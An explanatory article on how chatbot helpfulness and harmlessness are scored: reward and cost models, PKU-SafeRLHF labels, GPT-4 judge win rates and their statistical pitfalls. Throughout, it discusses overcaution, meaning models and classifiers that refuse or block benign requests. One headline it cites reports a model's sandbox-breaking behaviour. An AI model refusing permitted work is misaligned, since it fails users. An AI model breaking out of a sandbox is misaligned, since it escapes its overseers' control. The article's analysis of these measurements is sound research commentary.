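# Measuring the harmlessness and helpfulness of aligned chatbots: reward models, GPT-4 win rates, and where they disagree

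## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the ways of scoring them

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely next words for the text it receives. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further until its replies fit what people want. Researchers call the result an aligned model, by which they mostly mean one that is helpful and harmless. A helpful reply does what the user asked, correctly and completely. A harmless reply adds no danger, which means it does not assist a crime, expose anyone's private data, demean a group or push anyone towards self-injury.

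To find out whether a round of training has made a chatbot more helpful or more harmless, researchers need ratings of its replies. People can provide these, but researchers now leave much of the rating to other programs, which do not always agree on which model is best.

The most helpful reply to a request for a bread recipe is also harmless, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when a request is dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and points to the legal risks. The other gives a full, well-organized answer, which makes it more helpful but less harmless. To name one overall winner, a person has to decide how much harm a given amount of help can excuse, and people differ on that.

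Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label replies from the same round of training in two ways. When the workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, their agreement rate was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. When they gave a single overall preference, it fell to 61.65%. Separate questions improved agreement modestly, but the workers still disagreed often, and that disagreement affects any score researchers train on such labels.

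A needless refusal is the opposite failure to a harmful reply. For example, a model that declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program lets the user down without making anyone safer. A model can cut its harmful replies to almost nothing by refusing many harmless requests.

### From comparisons to a number

Researchers ask readers to compare replies rather than grade them out of ten, because different readers may give the same reply different grades. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two replies to it, and a label for the reply that the reader preferred. Researchers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to take a prompt and a reply and return a single number instead of words.

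The link between the comparisons and the number is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had chatbots to compare:

p(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and p is the probability that a reader prefers A. The sigmoid function turns the difference between the scores into a value between 0 and 1, which is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when A's score is much higher.

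Suppose a reward model for helpfulness scores the full answer about serial killing at 1.5 and the refusal at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 in 100 readers would find the full answer more helpful. When readers chose an answer that the model had rated improbable, training adjusts the model's parameters to make that choice more probable (the exact loss function varies between reward models).

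The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 77%. A helpfulness score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and an average of 1.5 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with an average of 4 from another. Harmfulness scores can be a partial exception. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful replies higher scores, on a safe-or-unsafe label for each reply as well as on comparisons. The labels fix zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

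The formula also assumes that all replies lie on one scale. If the labels mix helpfulness and harmlessness, the score will mix them in whatever proportion the labellers happened to apply. Researchers often read the output of such a general reward model as "overall quality", which overstates what it measures.

A language model can also rate replies without any training on preference pairs. Researchers give a strong model, called the judge, a prompt and two replies, and instruct it to pick the better one. Dai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. If one reply always comes from the same model, the baseline, then the other model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the other model's reply. The win rate depends on the wording of the instruction, the treatment of ties and the choice of baseline, since a weak baseline is easy to beat. Researchers can get separate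 win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness by asking the judge about each.

Scores of this sort serve in training as well as in testing, so the names of a few training methods are needed:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on preference pairs and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, often with an algorithm called PPO.
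- Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, raises the helpfulness score while it holds the average harmfulness score under a limit.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and uses the pairs themselves to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones; its variants alter the loss or the way pairs enter it.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

A fair comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness needs labels for both on the same replies. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released a Peking University dataset with both kinds of label. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs.

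Language models wrote most of the prompts. Alpaca3-70B, a Llama 3 model the team fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions, wrote 63.6%, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, which had no safety training, wrote 14.0%. The team took one category of harm at a time, wrote guidelines and sample prompts for it, and had the prompt-writing model produce three prompts of increasing severity. Smaller Alpaca models then answered each prompt once at their default settings and ten more times with more randomness, and the team kept answers that were readable and not too similar.

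More than 28 annotators, working with an AI system, then labelled the results. They checked each question-answer pair against 19 categories of harm, including violence, drugs, privacy violation, cybercrime and animal abuse. The label covers the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a firm refusal can count as safe. Annotators also gave each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and a person recovers from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to intervene. Severe harm does lasting damage to whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

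The dataset has preference labels for 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Some are "dual" labels, for which annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Others are "single" labels, for which the annotator weighed everything together and picked the better answer.

Ji and colleagues trained models on both sorts of label and compared each trained model with the one it started from. With single labels, Alpaca2 won 84.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness. With dual labels, it won 87.4% and 94.0%. For Alpaca1, the oldest of the three models, dual labels barely changed harmlessness (86.1% against 86.5%) but raised helpfulness from 81.4% to 87.3%. These figures favour dual labels, but the team used ordinary RLHF for the single labels and Safe RLHF for the dual ones, so the difference in training method could account for part of the gain.

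Because the team built so many of this dataset's prompts around categories of harm, the dataset is much less useful for measuring needless refusals. A model that declined almost everything would probably get excellent harm labels, and only the helpfulness labels would count against it.

### Why programs do most of the rating

Dai and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but explain that they could not rely on it alone because it takes too much time and money. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 1,000 prompts takes 45,000 comparisons. At a minute each, that is 750 hours of reading, before anyone repeats a comparison to check it. A reward model needs to score only the 10,000 replies, and it can later score an eleventh model's replies under the same criteria.

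Teams also use reward models for scoring because it is convenient. A team that trains a chatbot with RLHF has already built a reward model, so scoring every reply takes little extra work. The worry is that the team then tests the chatbot with the same model it used to train it. Dai and colleagues partly avoided this by building new "unified" reward and cost models for testing, which they did not use to train any chatbot. They built these models on data from all three of their training rounds, so the data still came from the same project.

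The researchers also had both GPT-4 and people rate replies from Alpaca-7B, the starting model, and its three successors, then converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The last successor, Beaver-v3, gained 244.91 points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in GPT-4's ratings and 363.86 in the human ratings. On harmlessness, the gains were 268.31 and 237.98 points, respectively. On the usual Elo scale, the helpfulness gains correspond to expected win rates against Alpaca-7B of about 80% and 89%, and the harmlessness gains to about 82% and 80%.

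Dai and colleagues describe the human and GPT-4 evaluations as almost consistent. That is fair for the direction of the changes, but the human evaluations showed a clearly larger improvement in helpfulness than GPT-4's did.

Their crowdworkers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, without comparing it to another reply or rating it on a scale. By this count, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

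### What the laboratories report in 2026

Large laboratories currently report results in a form more like that last count than a table of reward scores. They usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how the model did in tests before release. In the cards for its Claude models, Anthropic reports harmful replies and needless refusals separately, using a harmless response rate for requests that break its rules and an over-refusal rate for benign requests.

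Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests. Its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was clearer when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 assisted with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

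In cybersecurity tests inside its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Averaging the two rates would hide both changes. The trade-off is not inevitable. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released in July, had high harmless response rates on single requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

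Simple rates become less useful for comparing good models as scores approach the maximum. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, gave harmless replies to 99.78% of rule-breaking requests, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* treats that test as saturated. It focuses on benign requests, where refusal rates are small but still separate the models. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of these requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

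OpenAI has dealt with the same problem by making the test harder. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that the company built its tests of disallowed content for that model around the hardest cases, so that some categories still leave room for improvement. OpenAI also tested the model on prompts that resemble real user traffic. The failure rate on hard cases doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful reply, so there is good reason to run both tests.

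The most recent Claude release shows how much results can depend on what a laboratory chooses to count. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products announced on 9 November are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate programs called classifiers block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, and an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. That figure doesn't directly measure the model's own refusals, but it matters to users because Anthropic had conceded in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the classifiers would still block some benign requests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), thezvi sees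 noticeable slippage in the new model's own replies on some harmlessness measures, though most rates remain very high, and suspects that in many of the failures the model was right and the scoring rubric was wrong.

Anthropic's summary of the harmlessness tests for Opus 5.5 compares the model's results with those of Opus 5, without giving an average reward score or a win rate against a baseline. A rate of harmful replies is easier to interpret than either, because readers don't need to know which reward model or opponent was used, but a person or program still has to judge whether each reply was harmful. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's advice that developers should measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, and should check AI graders against human experts. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation about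 suicide, where a model that refuses every question would do well on a test that counts refusals but would leave a person in crisis without help.

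## How reward models turn a reply into a score

To score chatbots, researchers run each one on the same list of prompts, feed every prompt and its reply to a reward model, and average the results. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to compare D2O with ten other ways of training Alpaca-7B. D2O learns from replies people have labelled harmful, without needing human-approved ones. The test portion of the paper's PKU-SafeRLHF data has 1,582 prompts. For each trained model, the results table gives average scores from four reward models: one for harmfulness, one for helpfulness and two for general reward.

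The way a chatbot generates its replies affects its average score. Duan and colleagues let the models pick each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so a second run would give slightly different replies and a slightly different average. When Dai and colleagues scored their chatbots with reward models, they had the chatbots always pick the most likely word, which gives the same replies every time. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, also removed the randomness but cut replies off after 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for a thorough answer. Scores from the three set-ups would not be comparable even if all three had used the same reward model.

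### The Beaver reward model

Two scorers built for Safe RLHF produced the helpfulness and harmfulness columns in Duan and colleagues' table. The scorers share the name Beaver with the chatbots that Dai and colleagues trained.

Both scorers start as LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Such a model normally ends in a layer that rates every possible next token. Dai and colleagues removed that layer and put in a new one with a single output, which they set to random values. The rest of the network kept what it had learned from ordinary text. They then trained the helpfulness scorer on pairs of replies with this loss, a number that training tries to make small:

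loss = −log sigmoid(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

R is the helpfulness score. In the earlier example, the full answer scored 1.5 and the refusal 0.3. If readers found the full answer more helpful, the loss is 0.26. If they preferred the refusal, the loss is 1.46, and training changes the network more to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

Like the Bradley-Terry formula it comes from, this loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale. Dai and colleagues also used a small penalty on the square of each score, which keeps scores from growing very large. The penalty puts zero roughly in the middle of the replies in the training data, so a helpfulness score of zero doesn't mark the point where replies become acceptable.

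Dai and colleagues also switched off the penalty in the first of their three training rounds. This may matter for Duan and colleagues' results. Duan and colleagues link to Beaver models labelled version 1.0 but quote the accuracy of the "unified" models, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds, so it isn't clear which pair of models produced the results.

### The Beaver cost model and its zero

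The cost model's loss keeps the comparison of two replies and adds two terms for their safe-or-unsafe labels:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(worse) − C(better)) − log sigmoid(s(worse) × C(worse)) − log sigmoid(s(better) × C(better))

C is the cost, "worse" is the more harmful reply of the pair, and s is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The label terms are small when unsafe replies have positive costs and safe replies have negative ones.

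Suppose the full answer about serial killing has a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, because the gap is still 3. But the refusal, which annotators called safe, now has a cost of 9, and its label term rises from 0.31 to about 9. Training would push both costs back down.

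Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms by imagining a reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling a reply unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, so the label terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons. On this reading, a cost of 2 means about an 88% chance that annotators would label the reply unsafe, and a cost of −1 means about 27%. I would not rely on these percentages, because the comparison term and the penalty on large scores also affect the cost.

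Some evidence suggests that zero is a sensible dividing line between harmful and harmless replies. Alpaca-7B's scores on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts split almost evenly around zero, and the crowdworkers had also marked about half of that model's replies as harmful.

### How accurate the two scorers are

Dai and colleagues tested each scorer on labelled pairs of replies from their own project. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way as the label, so random guessing would give 50%.

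| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Harm ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified models have the lowest ranking accuracies, but their data was also the most varied. Accuracy at classifying replies as safe or unsafe fell after round 1, when the prompts also changed. From round 2 on, researchers on the team added attacks they had written against the latest chatbot, and these probably produced more borderline replies.

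A ranking accuracy near 70% is better than it looks, because the crowdworkers themselves agreed on only about two thirds of such judgements. No scorer could have matched all of their labels. Ranking two replies is also harder when both are safe or both are unsafe, and such pairs are common. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, Duan and colleagues found that both replies are unsafe in 47.08% of pairs and both are safe in 15.68%, so the safety label doesn't help decide which reply is worse in well over half of the pairs.

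Averaging over many prompts removes much of the error if the scorer's mistakes are random, but it doesn't correct a consistent mistake, such as overrating the harm of any reply that mentions poison. We can't tell from the accuracies above which kind of error the scorers make, or how well they agree with people outside the project.

### The two general rewards

Duan and colleagues wanted scorers from outside the Beaver project as well, and they chose two.

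One comes from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot. It is based on DeBERTa, a type of language model made for reading text rather than writing it, and has 304 million parameters, which makes it more than twenty times smaller than the Beaver scorers. Duan and colleagues list four sources of training data:

- WebGPT comparisons, in which people judged answers written with the help of a web browser
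- TL;DR, in which people compared summaries
- a set of synthetic instruction pairs
- Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, usually called HH

The training data cover harm, through HH, but also include much unrelated material. Duan and colleagues report an average ranking accuracy of 75.54% for the model. They also say, in a single sentence, that its training data include the Beaver dataset and that the measure is out-of-domain. These two statements conflict, and the Beaver dataset is not among the four sources they list.

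It is not obvious what this score measures. Duan and colleagues describe it in the main text as one of two measures of overall quality, but in the appendix they list it under the heading "General harmlessness".

In 2025, Pant used the same DeBERTa model to score replies from versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. Pant took the scores as a measure of harmlessness on one list of 50 prompts and of helpfulness on another 50. The harmlessness prompts all contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". Scores ran from about −10 to +3. After inspecting samples by hand, Pant counted a reply as harmless if it scored −3 or higher and as helpful if it scored above −2. There is no reason for either cut-off to be at zero, and another set of prompts might well need different ones.

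By this count, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO gave 66% helpful and 44% harmless replies. According to the abstract, this version did best on every measure, but in the paper's results, supervised fine-tuning alone gave 48% harmless replies, a difference of two replies across 50 prompts.

The other general reward in Duan and colleagues' table is ArmoRM, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They picked it because it was among the top five on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. ArmoRM scores several qualities of a reply separately, and a learned component called a gate sets how much each score counts towards the total. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets a total of 0.76 if the gate weights them at 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.34 if the weights are reversed. An average over a mixed list of prompts can therefore combine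 totals that weight safety differently, and the single number in a results table won't show this.

Duan and colleagues say both general reward models were trained on data unlike their own, but they don't list ArmoRM's datasets. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper alone how much harm data ArmoRM was trained on.

### Scales, averages and percentages

The harmfulness, DeBERTa and ArmoRM scores are spread differently, so a change in points on one can't be compared directly with a change on another. D2O lowered Alpaca-7B's average harmfulness score by 5.63 points, and raised its DeBERTa score by 1.40 and its ArmoRM score by 0.16. The ArmoRM averages for Alpaca-7B and the eleven trained versions all lie between 2.04 and 2.28, so a gain of 0.16 is two thirds of that range.

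In theory, a one-point gap under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the higher-scoring reply wins 73% of the time. In practice, the spread of a model's scores also depends on how consistent the labels were, how long training lasted and how strongly it penalized large scores. A two-point gain measured by one reward model can therefore be a smaller improvement than a one-point gain measured by another.

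Averages can also hide harmful replies, even with the cost model, where a score above zero marks a reply as harmful. Suppose model A gives 90 replies with a cost of −5 and 10 with a cost of +10, for an average of −3.5. Model B gives 100 replies with a cost of −3, for an average of −3. Model A looks safer by this measure, but only model A gave harmful replies. Dai and colleagues faced this problem in training because Safe RLHF limits the average cost, not the cost of each reply. They set the limit at zero in the first round and lowered it to −3 for the other two, which leaves a margin for replies above the average. In a results table, the share of replies with a cost above zero would be easier to interpret than the mean.

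Duan and colleagues note that unbounded scores are hard to compare, so their appendix expresses each change as a percentage of the starting model's score. I think this makes comparison even harder. The table below shows some of these percentages beside the raw averages. The starting models are Alpaca-7B and two other small chatbots, Qwen2-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. SimPO is a variant of DPO, and Safe SFT is supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred replies.

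| Starting model and training | Score | Before | After | Change in points | Published "improvement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, D2O | Harmfulness | 1.36 | −4.27 | −5.63 | +414% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, D2O | Harmfulness | 5.61 | −3.81 | −9.42 | +168% |
| Phi-3-mini, D2O | Harmfulness | −14.93 | −15.13 | −0.20 | +1% |
| Alpaca-7B, SimPO | Helpfulness | −11.86 | −2.98 | +8.88 | +75% |
| Phi-3-mini, Safe SFT | Helpfulness | −4.02 | −0.71 | +3.31 | +82% |
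| Alpaca-7B, D2O | DeBERTa reward | −2.77 | −1.37 | +1.40 | +51% |
| Phi-3-mini, Safe SFT | DeBERTa reward | −0.24 | −2.17 | −1.93 | −804% |

Qwen2-1.5B's harmfulness fell much further than Alpaca-7B's, but its percentage change is less than half as large because Alpaca-7B started close to zero, and dividing by a small number gives a large result. The −804% in the last row has the same cause.

Percentage changes in helpfulness and DeBERTa reward are meaningless because the zero point on each scale is arbitrary. D2O lowered Alpaca-7B's helpfulness from −11.86 to −13.17, which the appendix reports as an 11% decline. Adding 12 to every helpfulness score would not change the reward model's predictions, but the same decline would then be from 0.14 to −1.17, or 936%.

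The harmfulness score has a real zero, the border between safe and unsafe, but percentages don't suit it because the score can be negative. A 100% improvement would bring Alpaca-7B to that border, and it is hard to say what a further 314% would mean.

Percentage changes work for rates. Pant reports that supervised fine-tuning improved harmlessness by 14.29%, which correctly describes a rise from 42% to 48%, though in a sample of 50 that is three more harmless replies. For reward scores, it is better to give the difference in points, using one scorer and one list of prompts, and a measure of how widely the scores vary.

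### Combining helpfulness and harm in one number

With two scores for every reply, it is tempting to merge them. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score:

combined score = R − ν × C

The weight ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how much helpfulness a point of harm cancels out. In the running example, the full answer about serial killing has R = 1.5 and C = 2, and the refusal has R = 0.3 and C = −1. The two replies tie when ν is 0.4. Below that the full answer has the higher combined score, and above it the refusal does.

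No value of ν is neutral, because its effect depends on the scales of the two scores. This is true even of ν = 1, which looks like equal treatment. If a retrained helpfulness model ranked replies in the same order but with gaps twice as large, the tie would move from ν = 0.4 to ν = 0.8. The choice of ν can also change how whole models rank. On Duan and colleagues' averages for Alpaca-7B, SimPO has a higher combined score than D2O at ν = 1 and a lower one at ν = 5.

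Dai and colleagues trained chatbots on this combined score with seven weights from 0.01 to 100 and used GPT-4 to compare the results with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF, which raises the weight during training when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under the limit.

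The cost model's zero is useful when the weight is adjustable, because the algorithm needs a threshold to determine whether the chatbot is currently too harmful. A fixed weight doesn't require a zero, because adding 10 to every cost would lower every combined score by the same amount and leave the order of replies unchanged.

### Does the cost model flag harmless replies?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model often gives harmless replies a positive score, which would make zero much less useful as the cutoff between harmless and harmful replies. They offer theoretical and empirical reasons, and I find the empirical one more convincing.

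When both replies in a pair are safe, the comparison term still raises the cost of the slightly worse one, while that reply's label lowers it. Five replies to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, so Pandit and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their worked example, a very safe reply has a cost of −0.9, and a slightly less safe one ends up at about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

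The example depends on counting each label once per reply. In Dai and colleagues' formula, the label terms appear in every pair, so their number grows with the number of comparisons. Under that formula, the score of the less safe reply in the example settles at −0.45, however many pairs there are. More generally, when a safe reply's score is zero, its label exerts a downward push of 0.5 in each pair, and a comparison with any reply scored below zero exerts a smaller upward push. The loss function therefore doesn't force a network to misclassify such replies, though a real network still could.

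Another calculation in their appendix has a similar problem. It puts the safe reply where the more harmful one belongs in Dai and colleagues' formula, and so gives a loss of about 12 for a pair that the model scored correctly. With the replies in the right places, the loss is about 0.44.

Examples from Pandit and colleagues suggest that the cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to a reply's meaning. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The cost model rated this reply unsafe. It gave the same rating to a reply that refused to help with social engineering, calling it "dangerous and unethical".

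Their alternative is a classifier trained without comparisons. They retrained the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe. The training data deliberately include harmless replies that contain sensitive terms, such as an educational answer about ethical hacking. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a less safe reply.

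To compare the two scorers, Pandit and colleagues took a Safe RLHF-trained chatbot's replies to 1,000 prompts and had human experts check the ones each scorer marked as safe. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. Each scorer was right about 91% of the time when it marked a reply as safe, but the cost model missed at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. On replies from Pandit and colleagues' own chatbot, it missed at least 625.

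If these figures generalize, a chatbot's high average cost could partly reflect its vocabulary. A model that explains why a request is dangerous might score worse than one that declines in a few words.

However, Pandit and colleagues were testing their own classifier, on 1,000 prompts from their own test set. The result is also surprising, because Safe RLHF trains a chatbot to get low scores from this kind of cost model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, most of the trained chatbot's replies scored below zero, on the safe side, but here over 90% fell on the unsafe side. Harder prompts could explain part of this, but I doubt they explain all of it.

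Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts containing both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. On replies from the Safe RLHF chatbot, their classifier scored 0.91 and the older cost model 0.07. The older model did badly on both kinds of prompt, getting credit for 18 correct answers to harmless requests and 14 correct refusals of harmful ones. Sensitivity to words could explain both results, since a refusal often names the crime. But a cost model that rejects nearly all refusals would be failing on one of the easiest kinds of safe reply, and a mistake in setting up the comparison would produce much the same pattern. An independent team should repeat the test before anyone discards older results because of it.

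Dropping the comparisons also has drawbacks. Dai and colleagues had already tried training a chatbot against a plain safety classifier, which reduced harm much less than their combined cost model did. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way label can't separate a mildly harmful reply from a very harmful one, and that educational questions containing words like "hacking" or "poison" are still often misclassified. Their method also replaces comparisons only for harm. For helpfulness, they still train a reward model on pairwise comparisons with the same loss that Dai and colleagues used, and its scores still have no natural zero.

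## How GPT-4 win rates are computed

Unlike a reward model, GPT-4 gets its criteria from a written instruction. Papers often put the instruction's wording in an appendix, along with choices such as how to handle tied scores.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete example. The paper tests MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a series of chatbots, each balancing helpfulness and harmlessness differently. In the example, a user asks how to make an explosive device from household items. One reply describes a method, and the other refuses and warns that the attempt would be illegal and unsafe.

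A program puts the question and both replies into a template, labels the replies "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and asks GPT-4 to rate the harmlessness of each from 1 to 10. GPT-4 returns two numbers on one line, 1 for the instructions and 10 for the refusal, followed by a short explanation. If the trained chatbot wrote the refusal and the baseline wrote the instructions, the trained chatbot wins this prompt. The program repeats this for every prompt to get the win rate.

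A win counts the same whether GPT-4 rates the two responses 10 and 1 or 7 and 6. A chatbot could narrowly beat the baseline on 90 prompts, give dangerous instructions on another 10, and still have a 90% win rate for harmlessness.

Zhou and colleagues had the judge write its ratings before its explanation, as did Duan and colleagues. A language model produces text one token at a time, so an explanation written after the ratings can't have influenced them and may not describe how the model arrived at them. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reversed the order in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*. Their judge, a Llama 2 chat model, first answers the user's question, then criticizes the two replies using its own answer as a reference, and then picks one. They used these choices to train reward models, but the same procedure could produce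 win rates.

The verdict must also be in a form the program can read. Even with the critique step, Bao and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter judge gave no readable choice in 13.4% of harmlessness comparisons, against 0.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They discarded these cases. They suggest this happens partly because the judge sometimes rejects both replies as unacceptable, so discarding unreadable verdicts may remove some prompts on which both chatbots did badly.

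### One overall score or two separate ones

Duan and colleagues told GPT-4 to rate the harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail of both replies, and to prioritize harmlessness. They listed discrimination, legality, pornography, insults and privacy under harmlessness. GPT-4 then gave each reply one overall score from 1 to 10.

That score combines harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, but the instruction doesn't specify their exact weights. Suppose a cautious reply deserves 9 for harmlessness, 3 for helpfulness and 2 for detail, and a fuller reply deserves 7, 8 and 8. If harmlessness has a weight of 60% and the other two qualities 20% each, the fuller reply wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If harmlessness has a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, the cautious reply wins by 7.7 to 7.2. Both weightings put harmlessness first. GPT-4 may not calculate a weighted average, and it may treat one prompt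 differently from the next.

When two replies are equally harmless, the more helpful and detailed one wins. D2O had the highest win rate in Duan and colleagues' table, at 61.82%. In their sample replies, chatbots trained with DPO tended to refuse briefly, while D2O's refusals came with explanations and friendlier suggestions. Some of D2O's wins may therefore reflect better refusals rather than less harm. Duan and colleagues describe the win rate as covering both harmlessness and helpfulness, so it doesn't measure harmlessness alone.

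Zhou and colleagues measured harmlessness and helpfulness separately, using two prompts adapted from the Safe RLHF code. They told GPT-4 to consider only harmlessness in the first prompt, and in the second to consider only how well the reply addresses the question, even if the content is harmful. By the helpfulness standard, working instructions for an explosive should beat a refusal. Each chatbot gets two win rates, and a plot of one against the other shows how much helpfulness it gives up for safety.

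Zhou and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness of replies to dangerous requests violated its content policy, so they used an older model, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), for the helpfulness ratings. A difference between a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness win rates could therefore come partly from the use of different judges.

Their printed example of a helpfulness verdict also suggests that safety has some effect on the score. A user wants to beat up a classmate who is running against him for class president. Both replies advise against it, one in two sentences and the other with several peaceful alternatives, and the judge scores them 3 and 7. It credits the longer reply with warning the user about the consequences, which is arguably a safety merit. One example can't show how often this happens, and the judge's explanation may not be the real reason for the scores.

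Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, had the judge rate one chatbot's reply at a time. Their method trains models towards and away from a quality, then adds the difference between their parameters to those of a base chatbot. For the evaluation, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, first wrote a "standard answer" of up to 200 words to each prompt. The researchers then gave it the standard answer and the chatbot's reply, and had it score the reply out of 10 separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The instruction includes a reminder that the two are independent, so a harmful reply can still be helpful.

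Liang and colleagues averaged these scores instead of counting wins. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the base model, their method averaged 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness, and Safe RLHF averaged 5.94 and 8.44. Averages reflect the size of each difference, which a win rate does not record. But averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and GPT-4o may not use the scale that way.

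The prompts differ in what they count as "harmless". Liang and colleagues count a misleading reply as not harmless. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a checklist that doesn't include false information, and Duan and colleagues' list is nearly the same. A confident but wrong answer about history could therefore lose harmlessness points under Liang and colleagues' instruction but not under the other two.

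### Swapping the order of the replies

A judge may favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever reply comes first. Two replies that both deserve a 6 would then get 7 and 6. If the trained chatbot's reply always came first, every such tie would be counted as a win for the trained chatbot.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the positions of the replies. In this example the second run gives 6 and 7, so the averages are equal and the result is a tie. A stricter rule counts a win only if the same reply wins both times. Both methods double the number of calls to the judge. Choosing the order at random for each prompt avoids the extra calls. Some verdicts will still be wrong, but the errors will no longer systematically favour one chatbot.

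Bao and colleagues found that the order of the replies had a large effect on small judges. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose the more helpful of two replies without the critique step, their measure of bias towards option A was 82.3%, and it was still 37.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures don't carry over to GPT-4, but they show why the order needs attention. To counter the bias, Bao and colleagues repeated each choice several times, with each reply in each position equally often, and took a majority vote. They discarded a pair if the margin was less than two votes, so with four votes they would keep a 3–1 result but not a 2–2 result.

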